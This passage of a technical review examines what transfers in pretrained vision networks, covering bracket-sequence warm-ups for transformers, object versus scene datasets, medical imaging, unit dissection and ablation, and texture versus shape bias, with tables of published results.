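A vision transformer normally first turns each image patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then exchange information between patches through a mechanism called attention. Shinnick and colleagues bypassed the first step and instead gave each of 128 symbols its own list of random numbers. The symbols were the opening and closing forms of 64 kinds of bracket. The lists stayed fixed, so the network could learn only in the layers above.

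The brackets were always correctly nested, as in ( [ ] < > ). The researchers hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to fill them in. If the last symbol of this example is hidden, it must be a round bracket, because only the round one is still open. In long sequences, the network has to keep track of many open brackets and match symbols that are far apart.

After this warm-up, they discarded the symbol lists and the layer that predicted brackets, restored the ordinary patch-reading step and trained the whole network on ImageNet as usual. The warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, about 1% of the 385 million image presentations that followed. Final accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. A network with the warm-up could also match the ordinary one with 28% fewer image presentations. This mainly reduces training time rather than the number of photographs needed, because the 385 million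 presentations were about 300 passes through the same photographs.

The effect partly persisted after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-100, the network with the warm-up reached 89.2% and the one without it reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 0.1 points.

To find out what caused the improvement, they trained a smaller transformer on CIFAR-100 with different kinds of warm-up, or with only some of the warmed-up weights.

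| Starting weights | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Random initialization | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| Brackets that close but may cross, as in ( [ ) ] | 70.1% |
| Random symbols followed by an exact copy | 66.4% |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.2% |
| Nested brackets, then weights shuffled within each layer | 69.5% |
| Nested brackets, first four layers only | 68.9% |
| Nested brackets, middle four layers only | 70.2% |
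| Nested brackets, last four layers only | 71.7% |

Shuffling the brackets kept the frequency of each symbol but removed the nesting, and the benefit disappeared. Shuffling the trained weights kept their scale but removed most of the benefit, so scale can explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points. The last four layers alone gave nearly the full improvement and the first four gave very little, which is the reverse of the pattern for fractals.

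Shinnick and colleagues also tried a warm-up on the same number of fractals, which gave 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 64.6%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to fractals because networks normally train on them for much longer, and because the researchers afterwards reset the patch-reading step, the part of the network closest to the pixels.

These results are for transformers and may not extend to convolutional networks. A transformer with random weights has to learn which patches to combine, while a convolutional network always combines neighbours. Some of the improvement may come from making up for this disadvantage. Without any warm-up, a formula that sets the initial attention weights to resemble those of trained transformers raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.7%. Convolutional networks have no attention weights, so they could not improve in this way.

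Shinnick and colleagues found that pretraining on brackets improved the upper layers of a transformer, even though brackets provide no knowledge of objects or scenes. The location of a benefit is therefore not enough to identify its cause. If pretraining on animals helps a landscape network mainly through its upper layers, those layers still may not contain knowledge of objects or scenes.

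## Transfer between real datasets: objects, scenes and medical images

If networks reuse object and scene content, a network trained on one kind of photograph should transfer best to other photographs of that kind. Researchers can test this without altering any images or labels by training the same network design on two real datasets and testing both trained networks on a range of target datasets. The two datasets that best match the contrast between animals and landscapes are ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals, and Places, which shows scenes such as coasts, bedrooms and forest paths.

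### Objects and scenes in both directions

Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, trained a network much like AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs from Places, in 205 classes. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each target, they froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 outputs of each network's seventh layer.

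| Target | What it contains | Trained on Places | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 397 kinds of scene | 54.3% | 42.6% |
| MIT Indoor67 | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| Scene15 | 15 kinds of scene | 90.2% | 84.2% |
| Caltech-101 | Objects | 65.2% | 87.2% |
| Caltech-256 | Objects | 45.6% | 67.2% |
| Action40 | 40 human actions | 42.9% | 54.9% |
| Event8 | 8 sports events | 94.1% | 94.4% |

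Features from the better-matched source scored 6 to 12 points higher on scenes and about 22 points higher on the two object datasets. On the scene dataset SUN397, a method based on hand-designed features had already reached 47.2%, which was better than the object-trained features.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap a good deal. On SUN397, the fine-tuned scene network reached 56.2%, while an earlier study had reached 52.2% by fine-tuning a network trained on ImageNet. *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) lists 35.7% for AlexNet without pretraining, a figure from the same earlier study. Pretraining on scenes therefore added 20.5 points and pretraining on objects added 16.5, about 80% as much. When a scene classifier can be fine-tuned, the subject of the source photographs matters much less than whether the network was pretrained at all.

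The remaining 4 points probably overstate the effect of subject. Zhou and colleagues took all 205 class names for Places from the SUN collection, which is also the source of SUN397. They removed duplicate photographs, but the scene network had still trained on many of the classes in SUN397. A network trained on some kinds of landscape and moved to others would not have that advantage.

In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with newer networks and a version of the Places dataset with 365 classes and 1.8 million photographs. They also trained a VGG network on both collections at once.

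| Source for VGG | SUN397 | MIT Indoor67 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 63.2% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet | 48.3% | 64.9% | 88.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 61.8% | 79.5% | 88.2% | 76.0% |

VGG did better than AlexNet whether they were trained on objects or scenes. This fits *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better. But on the scene dataset SUN397, VGG trained on objects still did worse than the smaller scene-trained network of 2014, so its better design did not make up for training on the wrong kind of image.

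The network trained on both collections came close to the better of the two single-collection networks on every target in the table, and sometimes beat it. In all three networks, the features came from a layer with 4,096 outputs, so the size of that layer can't explain why the Places network did badly on objects. More likely, training on its photographs and labels did little to develop features that distinguish one object from another.

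Object and scene networks hardly differ in their lower layers. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, a companion study from 2014, found which photographs most strongly activated the units in each network, using a pool of about 100,000 object photographs and 108,000 scene photographs. If a unit had no preference, about 48% of its top photographs would be object photographs. In the second layer, the share was 55% for the object network and 47% for the scene network. By the seventh layer, the figures were 78% and 24%. The preference for one kind of picture thus develops mostly above the second layer, much as the losses in the man-made/natural transplant grew with depth.

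### The same classes in different collections

ImageNet and Places differ in other ways besides subject. In 2014, Places supplied twice as many training photographs as ImageNet. ImageNet has five times as many classes, including many breeds of dog, so its labels require much finer distinctions. An object usually fills much of an ImageNet photograph but only a small part of a scene. A network trained on ImageNet may therefore have learned to detect a chair or a tree at a larger size than it usually appears in scenes.

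Zhou and colleagues measured how much the choice of image collection matters when the scene categories stay the same. They picked 88 categories shared by ImageNet, SUN and Places, and trained linear classifiers on each collection's photographs. All the classifiers used features from the same network trained on ImageNet.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on SUN | Tested on Places |
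|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.6% | 62.8% | 44.6% |
| SUN | 49.2% | 63.3% | 37.0% |
| Places | 60.3% | 69.5% | 54.2% |

On photographs from Places, a classifier trained on ImageNet's pictures of the same 88 scene categories scored 9.6 points lower than one trained on Places. Although the classes were identical, this gap is nearly as large as the 11.7-point gap between object-trained and scene-trained networks on SUN397. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because only the final classifier changed in the 88-scene experiment. But a difference of about ten points between two training sources is clearly not enough to show that the network has learned about the subjects of their pictures.

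The number of training photographs matters too. When the training sets were the same size, the classifier that did best on each test set was always the one trained on the same collection. When each classifier was trained on its full collection, the one trained on Places beat the one trained on SUN, even on SUN's test set.

Collections also differ in how varied their pictures are. Zhou and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of the same kind of scene from SUN, ImageNet and Places, and asked which pair looked most alike. People chose a pair from SUN 50% of the time, ImageNet 33% and Places 17%. A network that learns bedrooms from Places is therefore trained on more varied examples, which may make its features more general whatever the target.

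A fair comparison of animals and landscapes as training sources would need equal numbers of classes and photographs, similar framing and similarly detailed labels. None of the comparisons between whole datasets comes close to meeting these conditions.

### Which properties of ImageNet matter

One way around the problem is to change one property of a single dataset at a time. Huh and colleagues pretrained AlexNet on altered versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it to locate objects in Pascal VOC, recognize human actions, and classify scenes in SUN397.

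They first reduced the number of photographs. The average precision for locating objects was 58.3 out of 100 with about 1,000 photographs per class, 57.0 with 500, and 54.6 with 250. Random initialization gave 41.3, so a quarter of the photographs provided 78% of the improvement over random initialization. Accuracy on ImageNet itself depended much more on the number of photographs.

Next they kept all the photographs but made the labels coarser by merging related classes in the WordNet hierarchy. With 127 coarse classes instead of 1,000, the score for locating objects fell from 58.3 to 55.5 and accuracy on SUN397 fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. About 80% of the benefit remained in both cases. With 918 or 753 classes, the networks did slightly better on scenes and actions than with all 1,000, though each scene result comes from a single run and the differences may be due to chance.

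The fine labels of ImageNet are thus not essential. A network seems to learn many fine distinctions even when its labels don't require them. Huh and colleagues used the features of the network trained on 127 coarse classes to find each photograph's nearest neighbours. These neighbours identified the fine class, such as a particular breed, with an accuracy only about 15% lower than when the network was trained on the fine classes.

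If coarse labels are enough for a network to learn much of the difference between dog breeds, then the network trained on man-made things in the 2014 man-made/natural transplant was probably limited more by the lack of dog photographs than by the lack of breed labels.

Huh and colleagues also removed every ImageNet class that overlaps with Pascal VOC, which left 771. After training on these, the network located Pascal VOC's objects nearly as well as after training on all of ImageNet. The benefit therefore can't depend much on labelled examples of the target's objects. It could still depend on parts that many objects share, such as wheels, legs and eyes, or on textures and outlines.

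It is less clear whether a fixed number of photographs should cover many classes or provide many examples of each. Huh and colleagues found a slight advantage for fewer classes with more images per class. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* notes that earlier studies of frozen features disagreed on this. In the fractal experiments of Kataoka and colleagues, adding classes helped more than adding images per class. This may not conflict with Huh and colleagues' result, because fractal classes are easy to generate in large numbers and differ greatly from one another, whereas new ImageNet classes are often similar to existing ones.

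### Does a closer source help more?

To see whether the benefit falls with the distance between source and target, researchers need a way to measure that distance. A common choice is the Fréchet distance, which compares how the features of a trained network are distributed in the two datasets. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treating both distributions as bell curves, it is

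(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If a feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 in animal photographs, and 5 with a standard deviation of 3 in landscapes, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. The full version uses all the features of a layer and also compares the correlations between them.

Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, tested this and 22 other measures in over 42,000 experiments. In the main experiments, they pretrained networks on ImageNet, Places, and two image collections, one of animal and plant species and one of birds. They fine-tuned each network on 12 target datasets, which included objects, scenes, textures, aerial photographs and retinal scans. Then they checked whether each measure ranked the targets in the same order as the actual results.

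Most distance measures predicted the relative gain over random initialization fairly well, with closer targets gaining more. But closer targets tended to have lower final accuracy, probably because final accuracy depends heavily on how hard the target is. A network can score well on a distant but easy target even if pretraining did not help.

Another experiment used DomainNet to keep the classes the same and change only the style of the pictures. Distance again predicted the relative gain, and did so better than most of the other measures. Features that didn't depend on an object's appearance should help about equally with photographs and drawings of a dog, so the result suggests that much of what transfers is tied to appearance. However, some styles may also be easier to learn from scratch.

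Overall, a simple test of the pretrained features best predicted how much pretraining would help. Sorkhei and colleagues set aside a fifth of the target's training photographs and classified each one by a vote among the 200 most similar photographs in the rest, without training the network on the target. To predict the relative gain, they compared the score with that of a randomly initialized network. Pretraining helped most where its features already grouped the target's classes. Better-conditioned weights alone would not produce this pattern, so the accuracy gain seems to come largely from the features themselves, which could group the classes by texture or colour as well as by content.

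Pretraining on a dataset very different from the target can hurt performance. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights or from weights trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Network | Random initialization | Change with MNIST weights | Change with ImageNet weights |
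|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.4% | −1.0 points | +2.4 points |
| LeNet, a small early network | 70.9% | +1.8 points | – |

White digits on black have edges but no colour, shading or background. Pretraining a ResNet-18 on them was slightly worse than starting from random weights. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then on digits and then on CIFAR-10, it reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 85.8% without the digit step. Training on digits evidently undid most of the benefit of ImageNet.

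LeNet, however, gained from the same digits, so the effect of a source depends on both the network and the target. The statistical test behind the one-point loss compares two networks' answers on the same test images and does not account for variation between training runs. The training settings also seem to have been far from ideal, since Jordan's much smaller network did far better when trained from random weights. Better training might shrink the differences.

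Sources with a narrow subject can still help with scenes. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, found that features learned from faces helped somewhat with indoor scenes, but little with flowers.

### How many target photographs are enough

The benefit of pretraining also depends on how much the network can learn from the target data alone. In experiments by He and colleagues, object detectors trained from random weights caught up with pretrained ones with 10,000 photographs and enough training steps, but not with 1,000 photographs.

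Soekhoe (2016), in *On the Impact of Data Set Size in Transfer Learning*, looked for the point where copied layers stop being useful. He used small versions of ImageNet and Places with 64×64-pixel images, and split each into a source half and a target half with different classes. He then trained AlexNet on fewer and fewer target images, either freezing one to seven layers copied from a network trained on the source half or fine-tuning all of them.

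Freezing the first three layers gave the best results with up to 300 photographs per class for objects and up to 900 for scenes. With more photographs, training all the layers worked better, as one would expect if freezing helps mainly by reducing overfitting. The thresholds are closer in total photographs, at 30,000 for objects and 45,000 for scenes, because there were 100 object classes and only 50 scene classes.

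For scenes, fine-tuning every layer worked worse than training from random initialization at every dataset size except the smallest, 500 photographs per class. Soekhoe suggests that the pretrained weights led training into a poor local minimum. The training steps may also have been too large, since he used the same schedule throughout, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally need smaller steps than randomly initialized ones. The source dataset also had only 50,000 photographs, so it had little to add to a target of about the same size.

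His results support the idea that lower layers are useful for new scenes. But he did not test frozen random layers, so the results do not show how much of the advantage came from learned filters and how much from having fewer weights to train.

### The dispute over medical images

Hospitals often have few labelled scans, so pretraining on ImageNet became standard in medical imaging, even though X-rays look very different from ImageNet's photographs. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues tested this practice on large sets of chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They found that pretraining sped up training but improved accuracy very little. Random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones gave part of the speed-up.

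Mean-and-variance initialization keeps only the mean and variance of each pretrained layer's weights. If a layer consisted only of vertical-edge filters with rows (−1, 0, 1), the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation about 0.82. Random weights drawn with that mean and standard deviation would have the same typical size, but hardly any of the resulting filters would detect a vertical edge.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas et al., 2022) challenged the conclusion by repeating the test on five datasets of very different sizes. The scores below are for ResNet-50, out of 100 and averaged over five runs. Each dataset is scored with its usual measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. The distance is the Fréchet distance from ImageNet.

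| Target | Images | Distance | Random initialization | Scale-matched random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 96.0 |

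On the two largest datasets, pretraining added about one point or less. For lymph node tissue, the scale of the pretrained weights accounts for nearly all of that gain. On the three smaller datasets, pretraining added 4 to 13 points, most of which disappeared when only the scale of the weights was transferred. For skin lesions, random weights matched to the pretrained scale did worse than ordinary random weights.

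Both findings can therefore be correct for their own data. A convolutional network trained on hundreds of thousands of scans can learn suitable features from them, so pretrained features add little, and the main benefit of pretraining may be a suitable scale for the initial weights. The network can't learn features as well from a few thousand scans, so ImageNet features help even though they come from ordinary photographs. Matsoukas and colleagues describe the earlier result as an isolated case in which the target dataset was large and very different from ImageNet.

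The number of target images evidently does not by itself determine how much of pretraining's benefit comes from scale. In one experiment, Raghu and colleagues used only 10,000 retinal photographs, and scale still accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With about as many mammograms, it accounted for 1.4 of 3.8 points.

Size and distance are also hard to separate in these five datasets, since the two largest are the two farthest from ImageNet. The chest X-rays might have gained little because there are so many of them or because they look so unlike photographs. Measuring the gain from ImageNet pretraining as the X-ray set shrinks would help to decide. In 2026, Li and colleagues trained a network modelled on the fly's visual system with only 14,815 chest X-rays, and ImageNet pretraining raised its accuracy from 92.2% to 92.6%. Such a small gain on a fairly small dataset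 suggests that distance matters as well. But the network is unusual, and its 92.2% accuracy from random weights left it less room to improve.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the network's design. Matsoukas and colleagues tested DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Pretraining raised its score from 68.4 to 89.4 on retinal photographs, and by 5 points even on the 224,316 chest X-rays, where scale-matched weights gave no benefit. Much of what a transformer reuses may be a bias towards neighbouring patches, which convolutional networks have built in, so these gains are weak evidence of what a convolutional network would reuse.

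### Which layers help with medical images

To find out where the reused features are, Matsoukas and colleagues copied the pretrained weights up to a certain depth and gave the layers above scale-matched random weights. In convolutional networks trained on small datasets, each additional group of copied layers improved the score a little. On large datasets, the number of copied layers made no difference. In transformers, nearly all the benefit came from the early layers.

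Training speed followed a different pattern. Convolutional networks converged faster when more layers were copied, roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The example given is ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, where pretraining hardly changed the final score. So upper layers trained on photographs of dogs and furniture seem to save time even on X-rays. If the layers above the copied ones had scale-matched weights here too, as in the other experiments, scale can't be the reason. The reason might be better conditioning, or general features of texture and shape that the network could also have learned from the X-rays, but more slowly.

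Some evidence supports the second possibility. Using centered kernel alignment, they compared networks that started from pretrained weights with networks that started from random weights of matching scale. After training on the medical images, the convolutional networks had developed similar features from both starting points, except in the last layers. This conflicts with the near-zero similarities that Neyshabur and colleagues reported for chest X-rays, and it fits better with other evidence that separately trained networks learn much the same lower layers. For these layers, pretraining may mostly provide features early that the network would have learned from the target data anyway.

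The gain on skin lesions is the best evidence in these experiments that convolutional networks reuse learned features, since scale alone made the result worse. The images are close-up colour pictures of skin, and they are the closest of the five datasets to ImageNet. But ImageNet has no classes for moles or melanomas, so the network most likely reused an ability to detect small differences in colour, texture and outline, which it can learn from pictures of animals.

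## Whether the upper layers carry object and scene content

Networks trained on scenes classify new scenes more accurately than networks trained on objects, but accuracy alone doesn't show which features cause the difference. Researchers have therefore examined what units in the upper layers respond to and how a network's predictions change when those units are removed. In these studies, a unit is a whole feature map, the output of one filter at every position.

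### Object detectors without object labels

The AlexNet that Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues trained on Places in 2014 is a useful case because its training labels named only places. Any units it has for beds or trees would have formed without object labels. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* describes two ways of looking for such units.

In one test, the researchers removed outlined objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network's prediction became wrong. The remaining content was roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. In bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96%.

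The other method used online workers, who looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, named what the regions had in common and marked those that didn't fit. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, and six each responded to a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet had 15 units for dogs.

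The number of units that responded to an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the best clue. Training therefore seems to produce units for whatever separates the classes. A network trained on animals would mostly have units for kinds of animals and their parts, and would have units for water or foliage only where the background helps identify the animal.

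### Matching units to outlined regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced most of this human judgement with a calculation. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, most of them outlined to the pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and compared the region M above the threshold with the region L that shows a concept:

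IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This "intersection over union" uses pixel counts summed over all the images. If a unit is above its threshold on 100 pixels, lamps cover 60 and the two regions share 40, the score is 40 / (100 + 60 − 40), or 0.33. Each unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. Two 100-pixel regions that share only 8 pixels would pass this low cutoff.

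A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), includes a table that breaks down the scene-trained AlexNet's units by layer. The table is based on people's descriptions of the units and includes only units whose description other people accepted.

| Layer | Units | With an accepted description | Colour | Texture or material | Object part | Object | Scene |
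|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 66 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 81 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 31 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Objects account for 4% of the described units in the first layer and 59% in the fifth. The automatic labels agree only partly with these descriptions. In the fifth layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones.

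A layer can contain object information that no single unit shows, so the number of detectors does not measure how much the layer represents. Bau and Zhou's team mixed the 256 outputs of the fifth layer by a random rotation, which keeps all the information but spreads it across units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet when they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

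### Switching units off

A high score shows only that a unit's output correlates with a concept. Two units that respond equally well to snow get the same score, even if the next layer gives one of them a weight of zero, so that it has no effect on the prediction. Setting each unit's output to zero in turn would reveal the difference. The photographs and the weights stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from removing that unit.

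Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed individual units from a scene-trained AlexNet. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell.

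This explains why earlier researchers found that highly selective units hardly matter. With 365 classes, losing 50 points in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Zhou and Sun's team chose the worst-hit classes after seeing the results, which exaggerates the typical effect, but it is unlikely that waterfalls, fountains and hot springs would be the worst-hit classes for a waterfall unit by chance.

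Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from a VGG network trained on scenes. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much each contributed to telling ski resorts from other scenes, then tested the network on photographs not used for the ranking.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes |
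|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

For one scene, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to chance.

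So the network does use these units for the scenes one would expect. But removing a unit doesn't show what it represents. A unit that detects bright white patches would also respond to snow, and removing it would make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts. The method can also understate a unit's importance if another unit carries the same information.

### Units that change their subject

In the longer dissection study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also followed single units through fine-tuning, in a transfer close to the case of animals and landscapes. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on Places and labelled the fifth-layer units before and after. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept. They sorted the other 117 by what the old and new concepts had in common.

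| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. Two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. In 82% of the units that changed, the old and new subjects were linked by shape, texture or colour, and in only 11% by type of object. The changed units in this network therefore mostly kept their sensitivity to a certain look. The 139 unchanged units may include many object detectors, but they also include colour and texture detectors.

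Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained InceptionV1 on photographs of celebrities' faces, in 3,000 steps of 10 photographs each. At several points during training, they synthesised images that excited the network's units. Several features typical of faces appeared after only 100 to 600 photographs. Similar patterns were rare in the upper layers before fine-tuning, so the network seems to have learned most of these features from the new photographs.

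Some face detectors in the middle layers developed from existing detectors for animal faces. ImageNet contains many animal faces at about the right size, and these detectors often needed only slight adjustment during fine-tuning. In the lower layers, fine-tuning mostly changed the colours that features responded to and kept their patterns.

Each unit also kept the spatial scale of its pattern, and these scales ranged from about 4 to 120 pixels across the network. This suggests that pretraining may also supply units already tuned to a range of sizes, whatever they depict.

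Szabó and colleagues call their evidence qualitative and warn that people readily make up stories about ambiguous pictures. They also didn't run the same test on a network that started from random weights, so the pictures can't show how much sooner pretraining made the face features appear.

### Texture or shape

A unit that responds to elephants might respond to their outline or only to their wrinkled grey skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by giving an object of one category the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such images from 16 categories to people and networks, and counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture.

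| | Answers matching the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to rely on shape, but they don't have to when trained on ordinary photographs.

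Relying on shape did not by itself improve transfer. At locating objects in Pascal VOC, the network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 70.7. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs scored 75.1, but the greater variety of its training images may explain the gain just as well as reliance on shape does.

A network can classify ImageNet photographs fairly well from texture and other small details alone. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose top units each depend on at most 33×33 pixels. A BagNet scores every small patch for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of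 ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in Geirhos and colleagues' study. Some of its clues had nothing to do with the object itself. For example, it often recognized the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet images from small patches, but not that ordinary networks do so. To compare the two, Brendel and Bethge masked several parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the effects of masking each part added up to the effect of masking them all. In VGG-16 they nearly did when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts more. Brendel and Bethge conclude that current networks rely on many "relatively weak and local statistical regularities".

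### Removing one cue at a time

The images with conflicting cues have drawn several objections. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The texture also brings colours and pieces of outline with it. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

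Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the blocks to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture, or removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the intact photographs. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Shuffled, 3×3 | Shuffled, 6×6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
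|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, networks trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns. Ground-level landscapes might fall in between, but the study didn't test them separately.

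By the researchers' own measures, the experiment weakened shape more than texture, since 6×6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape and smoothing left about half of the texture. Shuffling also disrupts local features. Each block is about 37 pixels wide, so under 2% of the possible positions of a 33×33 patch within the grid (25 of 1,369) avoid crossing a seam. A network that used only patches of this size would therefore suffer badly too. The experiment is good evidence against a reliance on very fine texture, but it is consistent with Brendel and Bethge's view that the useful features are local.

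Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how shape preference is scored. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the first recognizes almost nothing. They made separate shape and texture images for 20 categories and scored how high the correct category ranked among all of a network's guesses. On this test, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

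However, Kim and colleagues chose half of their categories for a distinctive shape and half for a distinctive texture, and made sure that networks could recognize both. Their test measures whether a network can use each cue when it is clear, not which cue it follows when the two conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of images with conflicting cues, and that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

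### Recognizing things whose appearance has changed

To judge whether this amounts to understanding, we need a definition that an experiment could show a network fails to meet. At the least, a network that understands what a dog is should recognize one in an unfamiliar style, take account of how its parts fit together, and need only a few examples to learn a related class.

Ordinary convolutional networks do poorly when an image's style changes. Geirhos and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of 16.4% on the repainted photographs, although the outlines were mostly intact. Networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. These pictures are far from what the networks had trained on, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity in general, but the ability being tested is how well networks handle unfamiliar pictures.

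The object units are also unstable. Bau, Zhu and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people could not see the change, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The outputs of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed none of these things.

Newer training methods help. CLIP and the ResNet-50 with modern training both held up better in Burgert and colleagues' tests, though the tests used damaged photographs, not images in new styles.

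### Parts and their arrangement

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, each pair from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets a point only if it recognizes both pictures, so guessing among the nine categories would give about 1.2%.

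| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
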